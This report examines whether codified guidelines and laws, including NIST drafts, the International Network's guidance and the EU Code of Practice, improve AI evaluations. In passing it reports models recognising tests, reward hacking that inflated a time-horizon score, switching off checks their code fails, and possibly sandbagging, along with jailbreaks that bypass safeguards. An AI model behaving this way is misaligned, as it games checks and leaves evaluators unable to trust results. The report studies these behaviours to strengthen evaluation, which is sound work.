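# Does codifying best practice in law or industry norms improve AI evaluations?

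## What is an AI evaluation, and what does codifying good practice mean?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. People run evaluations to support a claim or a decision. For example, a developer may use one to decide whether to release a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), and a government may use one to find out whether that model could help someone attack a computer network. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

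Governments, companies and standards bodies are nonetheless writing such practices down. Codifying a practice means putting it in a document that others must follow, or that their peers and regulators expect them to follow. Whether codification improves evaluations depends on what makes an evaluation good and on what the document says.

### The parts and kinds of an evaluation

Every AI evaluation links something abstract to something countable. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, illustrates this with GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The claim that a model "can reason" depends on the definition of reasoning, the task, the metric and the system tested. *A Conceptual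 Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes the model's version, settings, tools and query limit in that system.

Five kinds of evaluation recur in the literature. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, described most of them in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024).

- An automated benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that software grades, often with a second language model as the judge.
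- In an agent task, the model receives tools and a goal, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system, and works through many steps alone.
- In red-teaming, experts probe a model by hand for dangerous abilities or for ways around its safeguards.
- A human uplift study compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.
- A propensity test measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, for instance to deceive its user.

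UK AISI planned on a few days for a round of automated tests and several weeks for full red-teaming or an uplift study, so it used automated tests to decide where to run the longer evaluations. It warned against making strong claims from automated testing alone, and left open how well automated results predict the results of the longer evaluations.

### What makes an evaluation good

The criteria for a good AI evaluation come largely from older sciences. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues that AI tests, like instruments in other fields, should give consistent readings, produce results that generalise, and be refined over time. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a RAND working paper by Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, proposed four criteria for the European Union: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility, and portability, which means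 that other institutions can easily run the same test. Combining these ideas with the difficulties evaluators report gives a workable set of seven criteria: construct validity, external validity, reproducibility, adequate elicitation, statistical precision, independence and full reporting. Internal validity, the accuracy of a result within the test setting, is not listed separately because construct validity and statistical precision cover it between them.

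Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, which studies traits that can't be observed directly, such as extraversion. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that bars calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is poor evidence that a language model can do arithmetic with large numbers, which these models struggle with. Only 53.4% of the articles Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its stated target.

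External validity concerns whether a result holds in real conditions. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta's safety tests of Llama 3, which measured how often the model complied with harmful requests. Anyone could cheaply remove the model's safeguards by further training, so the result was a weak guide to the risk after release. Paskov and colleagues treat construct validity as a part of external validity, but it seems better to keep the two apart, since a test can measure hacking skill accurately in a laboratory and still predict poorly whether a model can break into a defended network. A newer threat to external validity is that models may notice they are being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if high scores might block its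 deployment. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had recognised an alignment evaluation, compared with none in the comparison condition. This makes the reassuring answers harder to interpret.

A result is reproducible if the same data, code and conditions yield it again. This is hard to achieve with AI models. *Best Practice*, a document on automated evaluation from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, pools advice from ten governments (counting the EU as one) and notes that output varies even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Companies that host the same model may also serve it in materially different forms.

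Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Too little elicitation can make a capable model look harmless. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget tested, so even that score is a lower bound. Evaluators can also inflate a score by tuning their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

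Statistical precision means how narrow the margin of error around a score is. In the 2025 review, 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

An independent evaluator has no stake in the outcome and is free to reach its own conclusion. The usual alternative is that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. But an independent evaluator with poor access to a model may run a worse test than the developer would. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short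 testing periods and restricted access make a false negative more likely, meaning that the evaluator misses a dangerous ability the model has.

Full reporting lets readers check everything else. OpenAI says a report should include the claim under test, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for distorted scores. The International Network adds that evaluators should keep complete logs, because an average alone doesn't show how the model arrived at its answers.

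These criteria can conflict. Giving every model the same software setup makes comparisons fairer, but a model that needs a different setup to do its best will look weaker than it is. The International Network acknowledges this trade-off and says that scoring should always be uniform, but prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

### How two competent teams can disagree about one model

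Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones, so that the score becomes an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in that estimate) is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05,

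where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. That is 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, roughly from 40% to 60%. Since n sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many questions: with 400, the interval is about plus or minus 5 points.

If two teams each draw their own 100 questions from the pool, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. A gap of up to two standard errors, or 14 points, would not be unusual. One team could publish 44% and the other 56% without either making a mistake.

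Real margins are often wider than this formula implies, because questions come in related groups. Several may concern one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage will get them all wrong. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the standard error about tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. Asking the model each question many times reduces the variance, but in Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, the reduction is at most two-thirds. For the 100-question test, that would lower the standard error from 5 points to 2.9 at best. The remaining variance comes from which questions happen to be on the test.

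Whether that remainder belongs in the margin of error depends on what a team claims. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the specific questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. A team can shrink its margin towards zero by repeating the test only if it claims benchmark accuracy alone. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and two teams with identical data can correctly report different error bars.

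Allowing repeated attempts creates a much larger gap. If a model succeeds at a task, such as exploiting a particular software flaw, in 10% of single attempts, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. A team that scores single attempts would report 10%, while a team that uses "pass@10", which counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts works, would report about 65%.

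Which figure is more useful depends on how the model is used. The 10% figure suits someone who has to rely on the model's first answer. For an attacker who can retry easily and see at once when an attempt has worked, the 65% figure is more relevant, and the average number of attempts needed for a success, here ten, may be more useful still. OpenAI recommends that reports consider the expected cost of a success where evaluators can measure success across repeated attempts.

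The 65% follows only if the 10% is the success rate on that one task. If it is an average over a hundred tasks, the share solved at least once in ten attempts could be anywhere from 10% to 65%. It is 10% if the model always solves the same ten tasks and never solves the others, and 65% if it has a one-in-ten chance on every task. Readers need the results for each task to know where in that range the model falls.

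Judgement can change a result as much as arithmetic can. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long a human would take) that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had earned credit through a shortcut. Without those, the estimate was about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. Whether to count these successes is a question of construct validity, and a team that had not read the records would have published the higher number in good faith.

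### How firmly a document binds

Forms of codified practice differ in what happens to someone who ignores them. Published guidelines, such as NIST's draft on automated benchmarks and the International Network's document, are a weak form because evaluators can choose whether to adopt them. UK AISI says the agreement among institutes in the Network's document "should enhance comparability between evaluations", but the document has no means of enforcement.

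An industry norm has the backing of the companies that share it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, first published an *Issue Brief* on early best practices, based on interviews and workshops with its members' safety experts. It later described its members' approaches to outside assessments. A company that departs from such a norm usually risks only its reputation with its peers and customers.

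A technical standard is a document from a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Adoption is normally voluntary, but a contract or law can make a standard binding by referring to it. NIST has proposed writing a "zero draft" for AI testing, a starting text that it would hand over to the ISO process. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor.

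The EU's July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has legal effect, though it is not a law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a company may choose to rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies with the EU's AI Act, but adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Act is a statute, the most binding form of codification, and requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models. Paskov and colleagues find the same range in older fields, from binding EU rules on evaluating chemicals to voluntary ISO documents for medical devices.

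How binding a text is does not determine how detailed it is. The International Network's nonbinding guideline suggests what percentage of test items to set aside for tuning, while NIST's proposed technical standard would not prescribe methods, because they change so fast. Criteria can also move between texts with different binding force. Three of the four criteria in the 2024 working paper now appear as definitions in the Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

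### What a document can codify

A document may codify the method of testing, for example by requiring evaluators to keep the questions they use for tuning separate from those in the final test. Such a rule directly changes how the test is done and can improve construct validity, elicitation or precision, but it can also entrench a poor method.

A law or norm may instead codify how evaluations are reported. A duty to state the number of questions and attempts would have let readers see why the two teams in the examples above got 10% and 65% for the same model, though it would not have changed either result. Such a duty could improve the tests themselves only indirectly, if somebody read the report and objected.

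Codification may also cover who tests a model and what access they get. Charnock and colleagues divide access into the model, information about it, and time. Model access ranges from "black-box", where evaluators can only send queries and read the output, to "white-box", where they can inspect the model's internal workings and train it further. Time ranges from no access before release to more than 20 business days. These rules affect independence and elicitation, and the burden falls mostly on the developer, which has to find staff to supervise outsiders and guard against leaks.

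### What counts as an improvement

Codification improves evaluations if it makes them do better on the seven criteria. More testing or more paperwork is not enough. A developer that adds twenty benchmarks on which every leading model already scores near the maximum learns almost nothing about how those models differ. Similarly, a 300-page report that omits the number of attempts is less useful than a single page that includes it.

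A better evaluation may also look worse to outsiders. When METR read its records more closely, the headline number fell by half, and adding accurate error bars can show that a confident ranking isn't justified. Better tests also may not prove that a system is safe. In 2024, UK AISI thought the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification.

Some of the criteria can be counted: in the review, 53.4% of benchmarks had evidence of construct validity and 16.0% included statistical treatment. A later review could use the same questions to check whether these figures have changed. The figures cover benchmarks in papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, so the tests that developers run before releasing a frontier model may be better or worse.

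## What do the voluntary guidelines tell evaluators to do?

The main voluntary guidelines on AI evaluations are five texts from 2024 to 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading AI developers, wrote two. NIST, the International Network and the research organisation RAND wrote one each. The later texts are much more detailed than the first. The two from governments deal mainly with automated benchmarks, but the evaluations that matter most for severe risks are mostly of other kinds.

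### Two reports from the developers

The Frontier Model Forum published *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* in 2024, when it saw "little scientific consensus" on how to test for particular dangers. The document briefly advises evaluators to consult specialists in the risk they are testing for, word each prompt in several ways, try both ordinary use and deliberate abuse, and test both the finished product with its safeguards and the model without them. They should also publish some test questions and hide the rest, so that outsiders can judge the test but developers can't train a model on all the answers.

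The Forum also asked evaluators to consider marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. A model that explains how to make an explosive adds little if a web search gives the same explanation. The result depends heavily on the baseline the model is compared against, and where scientists disagree about a risk, the Forum left the choice of baseline to open discussion among experts. The brief also contains no quantities, so a company that tried two wordings of a prompt and one that tried two hundred could both fairly claim to have followed it.

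The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is more useful to someone who has to run a test. It describes how member companies judge whether a model could help people build biological or chemical weapons, attack computer networks or automate AI research. In a relative capability assessment, developers compare a new model with one they have already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, they may need no further tests for biological risk. In a bottleneck assessment, they test the model on a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, whose absence experts think holds attackers back. In a threat simulation, novices attempt simulated versions of an attack's main steps, some with the model and some without, and evaluators compare their success rates. Developers can start with the cheaper methods and move to more expensive ones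 if those fail to rule out danger, though they may also run several at once.

The most demanding advice is on elicitation, where evaluators should match the effort of a realistic attacker. Safety training can hide an ability that an attacker could recover with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) or a little further training, so the Forum recommends keeping a version of the model that seldom refuses requests. People often find better prompts and tools within months of a release, so the Forum also recommends allowing a margin for improvement, and a reassuring result may need an expiry date.

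The developer still makes the decisive judgement. If a novice using the model performs "well below expert level" on the key tasks, the developer may take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. The Forum suggests several ways to set this threshold, which it calls one of the hardest parts of the work, but gives no figure. It also accepts that any method "that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". A guideline this permissive is hard to breach, which limits what anyone can learn from a company's compliance.

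### RAND's suggestions and NIST's draft

In November 2024, Paskov and colleagues wrote that no standards yet existed to promote the quality of evaluations of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Six months later, Paskov and three co-authors published a first attempt at what such standards could contain, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025). They gathered practices from machine learning, statistics, psychology, economics and biology and sorted them into four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. The intended readers include companies whose models are subject to the EU AI Act's evaluation requirements.

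RAND's text is unusual among the five in covering human uplift studies as well as benchmarks. RAND says only that the practices it collects "may promote" validity and reproducibility. Most of them have a track record in other fields, but compiling them can't show whether they have the same effect in evaluations of language models.

NIST followed in January 2026 with AI 800-2, its draft on automated benchmarks. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at companies that build or use AI and at independent evaluators. It drew on its own experience of testing frontier models with US developers. NIST called the practices "preliminary" and asked the public which were already established and which were only emerging. Comments closed on 31 March 2026. In early December, NIST's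 list of updates still included no final version.

### The International Network's document, step by step

The draft is unfinished but has already influenced international guidance. In December 2025, members of the International Network met researchers and companies in San Diego to look for common ground on automated evaluations. NIST reported that the preliminary consensus reflected much of its own work, including the draft. The Network then wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which openly builds on AI 800-2. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), this document was the Network's first best-practice guidance and was completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guidance is for independent evaluators, especially new ones, who run tests that other people have built.

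Evaluators should first decide why they are testing the model, then write "a precise and operational definition for what is being measured". They should also list what the definition excludes and measure its component skills separately. If a client asks whether a model "knows biology", for example, an evaluator might narrow the question to whether the model can answer graduate-level questions about viruses, and record that the test leaves out laboratory skill. This should improve construct validity a good deal, because it discourages people from using a narrow score to support a broad claim, but it can't ensure that the narrow question is the one the client needed answered.

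The Network next asks evaluators to survey public benchmarks, record what each is said to measure and inspect the questions by hand "where possible". They should avoid benchmarks that are too easy or too hard to distinguish the models, and consider whether the questions have leaked into training data. To decide how many questions they need, they should use a power analysis, which calculates the sample size needed to detect a difference of a given size. The evaluator chooses the size of that difference, which largely determines the number of questions. The document also warns that once evaluators decide to let software do the grading, they tend to drift towards testing skills that software can grade.

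The evaluator then designs the protocol, the full set of test procedures. Conditions should resemble real use as far as is practical. If a language model grades the answers, evaluators should compare its grades with human judgements on "a representative sample". The Network does not specify how large the sample should be or how much agreement is enough. It also treats it as an open question whether a cheaper version of a test still counts as good practice.

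The Network gives its most specific numbers for elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. This guards against the inflated scores that come from tuning on the final test, but it makes the final score less precise. On a benchmark of 100 questions, the final set would hold only 20 to 30. If the model answers half of them correctly, the 95% margin is about 18 to 22 percentage points either way, compared with 10 points for the full hundred. In a footnote, the Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the sets is usually what matters. An evaluator with a small benchmark would probably do better to tune on fewer questions or find a larger benchmark.

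When running tests, evaluators should start with small batches to catch faults, keep complete logs of the model's answers and the grader's decisions, and record the model version, host, code version and all settings. These instructions leave the least to judgement, and a reader can check whether a log exists much more easily than whether a definition was appropriate.

Evaluators should keep debugging throughout the evaluation. Models sometimes earn credit without doing the task, for instance by finding the answers online or by switching off a check that their code fails. Among other measures, the Network recommends cutting internet access where the test doesn't need it and using software to scan the records for cheating. Evaluators should also read transcripts themselves, particularly those of failures and odd results. If a model remarks that it seems to be in a test, the evaluator should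 report this and discuss how it affects the result. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure this.

One of the checks looks too weak. A company that hosts a model may serve a degraded version of it, so the Network recommends checking whether results on the first, experimental set of questions roughly match the developer's published scores. With five questions, this would catch only large faults. If the developer reports 80% and a bad configuration has cut the model's true success rate to 60%, the chance that the model still gets at least four of the five right is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵, or about 34%, so an evaluator who followed the advice could still go on to test a degraded model.

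Preregistration, a stronger safeguard, appears only in the glossary and not in the steps themselves, so a hurried reader could miss it. It means that researchers fix their plan before they collect any data, which stops them from choosing the analysis that gives the most pleasing answer. The Network calls it best practice and describes how to do it, with reviewed experiments and draft reports ready before work on the model starts.

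### The tests the Network left out

The Network deliberately left out how to build a new evaluation and how to interpret results. It also excluded red-teaming and other tests of safeguards, agent tests, propensity tests, human uplift studies, and assessments in which specialists judge whether a model performs at a professional level. It says it focused on automated tests because they are likely to be among the first that a new evaluator runs and because they work at scale. It may cover the other kinds in later publications.

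For severe risks, though, the excluded tests matter most. A benchmark can show that a model knows a lot about viruses, but evaluators need an uplift study or a threat simulation to learn whether a novice could use the model to complete the practical work. They need an agent test to learn whether a model can break into a network on its own, and the Forum acknowledges that even the usual hacking exercises capture only part of a real attack. To learn whether a model might deceive its operators, evaluators need a propensity test. The Forum considers expert red-teaming and uplift studies slower than automated tests but better evidence of real-world risk.

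Other texts fill some of these gaps. The Network refers readers to AI 800-2, a protocol by the evaluator METR and two research papers for agent tests, and to RAND for uplift studies. On 24 November 2026, NIST also asked for comments on a draft about uplift, SP 2400-801, in an announcement titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term now also in the name of the NIST centre responsible, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Comments close on 22 February 2027, so evaluators will not have a settled government text on uplift before then.

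NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) offers a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design new evaluations around its own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. This too is a first draft, from August 2026, and NIST intends it for every sort of AI system, from simple statistical models to agents. That breadth makes it adaptable, but someone designing a test of whether an AI system can help with biological weapons would still need a threat model from elsewhere.

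The guidance on interpreting scores is uneven. For statistical analysis, besides the third part of AI 800-2, NIST has published AI 800-3, a report that recommends analysing scores with an explicit statistical model. NIST applied one family of these statistical models to results from 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases this method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Evaluators must also decide what a score implies about danger, however precise it is. The Forum's 2025 report discusses this at length, but relies on expert judgement and safety margins.

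The voluntary guidelines cover red-teaming and propensity tests least. The Network excludes both. It names other guidance for agent tests and uplift studies, but none for these two. The Forum's 2024 brief contains a short recommendation to test against deliberate abuse. Its 2025 report does not cover how well new safeguards work or whether models behave as their developers intend (alignment). These texts give evaluators little help in deciding how hard to try to break a safeguard or in telling a deceptive tendency from a chance lapse.

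### Agreement, disagreement and adoption

The texts largely agree where they overlap. The Forum and the Network both want evaluators to start by stating clearly what they are looking for, to keep test questions out of training data, and to compare models with human performance where that helps. They also want evaluators to check whether a low score reflects inability or a refusal to answer. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the four organisations behind the texts did not arrive at the same practices independently. The Network built on NIST's draft, NIST took part in the Network's discussions, and the Network cites RAND.

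The guidelines disagree most clearly on how hard evaluators should try to draw out a model's capabilities. For dangerous capabilities, the Forum wants evaluators to estimate what a capable attacker could get from the model, if necessary by testing a version trained not to refuse. The Network asks only for elicitation "at a level relevant to the evaluation objective", and lets evaluators leave safeguards on or off as long as they justify the choice. Each position makes sense for its readers. A business choosing a customer-service model wants to know how it normally behaves, and an independent evaluator may have no access to a version without safeguards. But two evaluators could both follow the Network's guidance while testing the same model for help with cyberattacks, one with safeguards on and the other with them off.

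The texts also differ in what they ask evaluators to test. In 2024 the Forum asked for evaluations of whole systems, including the filters and other protections around a model, while the Network concentrates on models. The choice affects external validity, because the public normally uses the whole system, but someone who stole the model would have it without those protections.

None of the five is a technical standard. A 2026 NIST report lists methods and metrics for testing AI among the subjects that most urgently need standardisation. NIST plans to help by contributing a "zero draft" on AI testing to ISO.

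Adoption is hard to judge. By April 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published safety frameworks that rely on capability assessments of the kind the Forum describes. But the Forum was recording what its members already did, so their conduct isn't evidence that writing the practices down changed anything. NIST's draft is voluntary, and its most visible user so far is the Network. The Network's ten members back its own document, which notes that the EU's Code of Practice already requires valid and reproducible evaluations. But the document has no procedure for signing up or reporting compliance, so finding out how many evaluators follow it would require comparing their published methods with its instructions, one report at a time.

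## What do the laws require of evaluations?

The European Union requires providers of the most capable AI models to test them, and its Code of Practice describes how good the tests must be. California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish how they assess their models and then to follow what they publish. None of these laws specifies a test that a model must take or a score that it must stay below.

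### The EU's duty to test

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These risks come from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through the EU, seriously affecting public health or security, for example. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, providers must evaluate such models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

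The duty is binding, but the standardised protocols it calls for hardly exist. Paskov and colleagues found no standards for the quality of these evaluations in November 2024, after the EU had adopted the Act. The voluntary guidelines published since then give the least guidance on red-teaming, the method closest to adversarial testing. The requirements that a protocol be standardised and that it reflect the state of the art can also conflict. Standardising a protocol takes time, and the best evaluators may have moved on before the work is finished. A provider that ran a two-year-old standardised test would meet the first requirement but arguably not the second.

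The *Code of Practice* (2025) supplies much of the missing detail. Signatories can use it to show the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, that they meet their duties under the Act. The Code calls itself a "guiding document" and states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Some commentaries say that following it creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that the regulator would have to assume compliance unless it found evidence to the contrary, but the Act reserves that presumption for harmonised European technical standards, which are behind schedule. The AI Office could therefore find that a company's evaluations fell short of Article 55 even if the company had followed the Code. A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duty and must show compliance another way.

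### What counts as a rigorous evaluation under the Code

Signatories must assess at least four risks: that a model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, that it enables large cyberattacks, that it manipulates large populations or powerful decision-makers, and that people lose control of it. Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter sets out how they must evaluate models for these risks. It covers capabilities as well as tendencies and safeguards, which the voluntary guidelines mostly leave out.

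The *Code of Practice* requires every evaluation to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A company can show internal validity through, for example, "large enough sample sizes", repeated runs, close reading of transcripts or measures to keep test questions out of the training data. The Code gives no numbers for these measures.

How many questions are enough depends on the difference that evaluators want to detect. Suppose an older model answers half the questions correctly, and evaluators want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement at the usual 5% significance level. If each model answers its own random set of questions, the number needed for each is roughly

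n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true success rates. Detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes about 90 questions per model, while detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560. One company could use 90 questions and another 1,560, and both could say that their samples were large enough.

A company may show external validity by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. This documentation helps readers but doesn't remove the differences. Evidence of reproducibility may include a successful repetition by outsiders or the secure release of the test data and code to the AI Office.

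This list does not name construct validity. The AI Office could treat a badly chosen test as a failure of internal validity, since the Code's definition excludes "methodological shortcomings that could undermine the results". But Appendix 3 doesn't explicitly tell companies to justify drawing a conclusion about building weapons from a score on virology questions. Many of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed lacked evidence for this kind of inference.

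### Elicitation and the "state of the art"

The *Code of Practice* is more demanding on elicitation. Signatories must use techniques that are "at least state-of-the-art" to avoid underestimating a model and to reduce the risk that it deceives its testers, for instance by performing badly on purpose. The Code suggests adjusting the model's computing power, tools and surrounding software, improving the prompts and training the model further. At a minimum, evaluators must match the skill of the attackers in the relevant risk scenario. They must also give the model the tools it is likely to have when people use it.

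For signatories, this rule largely settles the disagreement between the Frontier Model Forum and the International Network over how much effort to put into drawing out a model's capabilities. Under the Code, a company whose scenario involves a well-funded criminal group can't reasonably stop at 10 million tokens if the group could afford 100 million. An increase of that size made a large difference in UK AISI's simulated cyberattack, so the rule could substantially change an evaluation's result. Its weakness is that the company writes the risk scenarios itself, so it can reduce the effort required by imagining a less capable attacker.

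Much of what the Code requires also depends on the meaning of "state of the art". The Code defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond that. The required level therefore rises as methods improve, without any change to the text. But companies and the AI Office may disagree about where the forefront is. Signatories must keep a justification for the methods they rely on and give it to the AI Office on request, so any such dispute would start from the company's own account.

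Signatories must also test whether their safeguards work, including against jailbreaks and further training meant to remove them. They must consider how people have got round the safeguards and how likely they are to weaken in future. The more a decision to release a model depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly they must test that safeguard. Under this rule, a company that considers its model harmless only because a filter blocks questions about pathogens should put most of its effort into trying to break the filter.

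### Staff, access, time and reporting

Some of the clearest rules in Appendix 3 of the *Code of Practice* concern what evaluators need to do their work. Teams must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk they are evaluating. The Code gives three examples of suitable qualifications: a PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, and three years of work in a relevant field.

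Evaluators must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need information such as past test results and relevant training data, enough computing power to repeat long runs, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that make the model look weaker than it is.

The Code says that evaluators should have at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. That is about four weeks, while Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Code gives the figure as an example, so a company could defend a shorter period, but it would have to explain why its case was unusual. The AI Office can check the number of days far more easily than it can check external validity. A month of access removes one common cause of bad tests, though a test can still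 be bad for other reasons.

Before releasing a model in the EU, signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report on their risk assessment. They must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years and provide it on request. But they must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. Independent researchers might therefore lack the numbers they need to find statistical mistakes, which leaves most of the checking to the AI Office.

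### Outside evaluators and the two exemptions

The *Code of Practice* requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff. It defines these evaluators as people or organisations that do not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and that are free from its control when they reach their conclusions. The company must give them the same kind of access, time and information as its internal teams. It may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without their express permission, which makes it harder for the company to learn the questions and train a model to pass.

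A company can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the safety chapter was published in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment. The company must know the reference model well, as it would know one of its own models, and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. For the new model to qualify, the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, and no other known difference can make it materially more dangerous.

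This exemption makes sense for a small, cheap model that is plainly weaker than one already on sale. It should rarely apply to a developer's new flagship, which normally scores higher than the last one. Cases in between are harder to judge because noise in benchmark scores can hide a real improvement. Suppose the reference model's true success rate is 50% and the new model's is 55%, and each answers its own random set of 100 questions. The standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the new model has roughly a 24% chance of scoring no higher than the old one. If the exemption required this result on three unrelated benchmarks with the same true gap, the chance would be about 0.24³, or 1.4%. The Code doesn't specify how many benchmarks to use, but it requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and other uncertainty.

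The Code also lets companies disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. The text seems to prevent a developer from using this exemption repeatedly, comparing each new model with the one just before it, until the latest is far more capable than any that outsiders have tested. A model that relied on the exemption has not completed the full assessment, so it would not qualify as the reference model for the next one.

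The other exemption applies when a company looks for qualified outside evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must start the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it appoints nobody, it may proceed without one, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Few organisations can test whether a model could help someone build nuclear or biological weapons, so a rule without this exemption might stop a release because qualified evaluators were busy. But the company judges who is qualified and how much weight to give to the missing evaluation, so a company that wanted to avoid outside evaluators would have some room to do so, although it would have to defend its search to the AI Office.

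### The Commission's own evaluations

Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the Commission itself evaluate a general-purpose model to find out whether the provider is meeting its obligations or whether the model poses systemic risks, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains. The Commission can do this whether or not the company has signed the Code.

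In March 2026 the Commission published a draft regulation on how it would use the power. According to the law firm CMS, the draft said the Commission could require access to a model through programming interfaces, source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure that hosts it. PPC Land notes that the draft created no new substantive duties for providers. The final regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Its text, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes a procedure for selecting independent experts to take part in evaluations. The rest of the regulation deals largely with the procedure that leads to a fine, including the company's right to see the file and answer preliminary findings.

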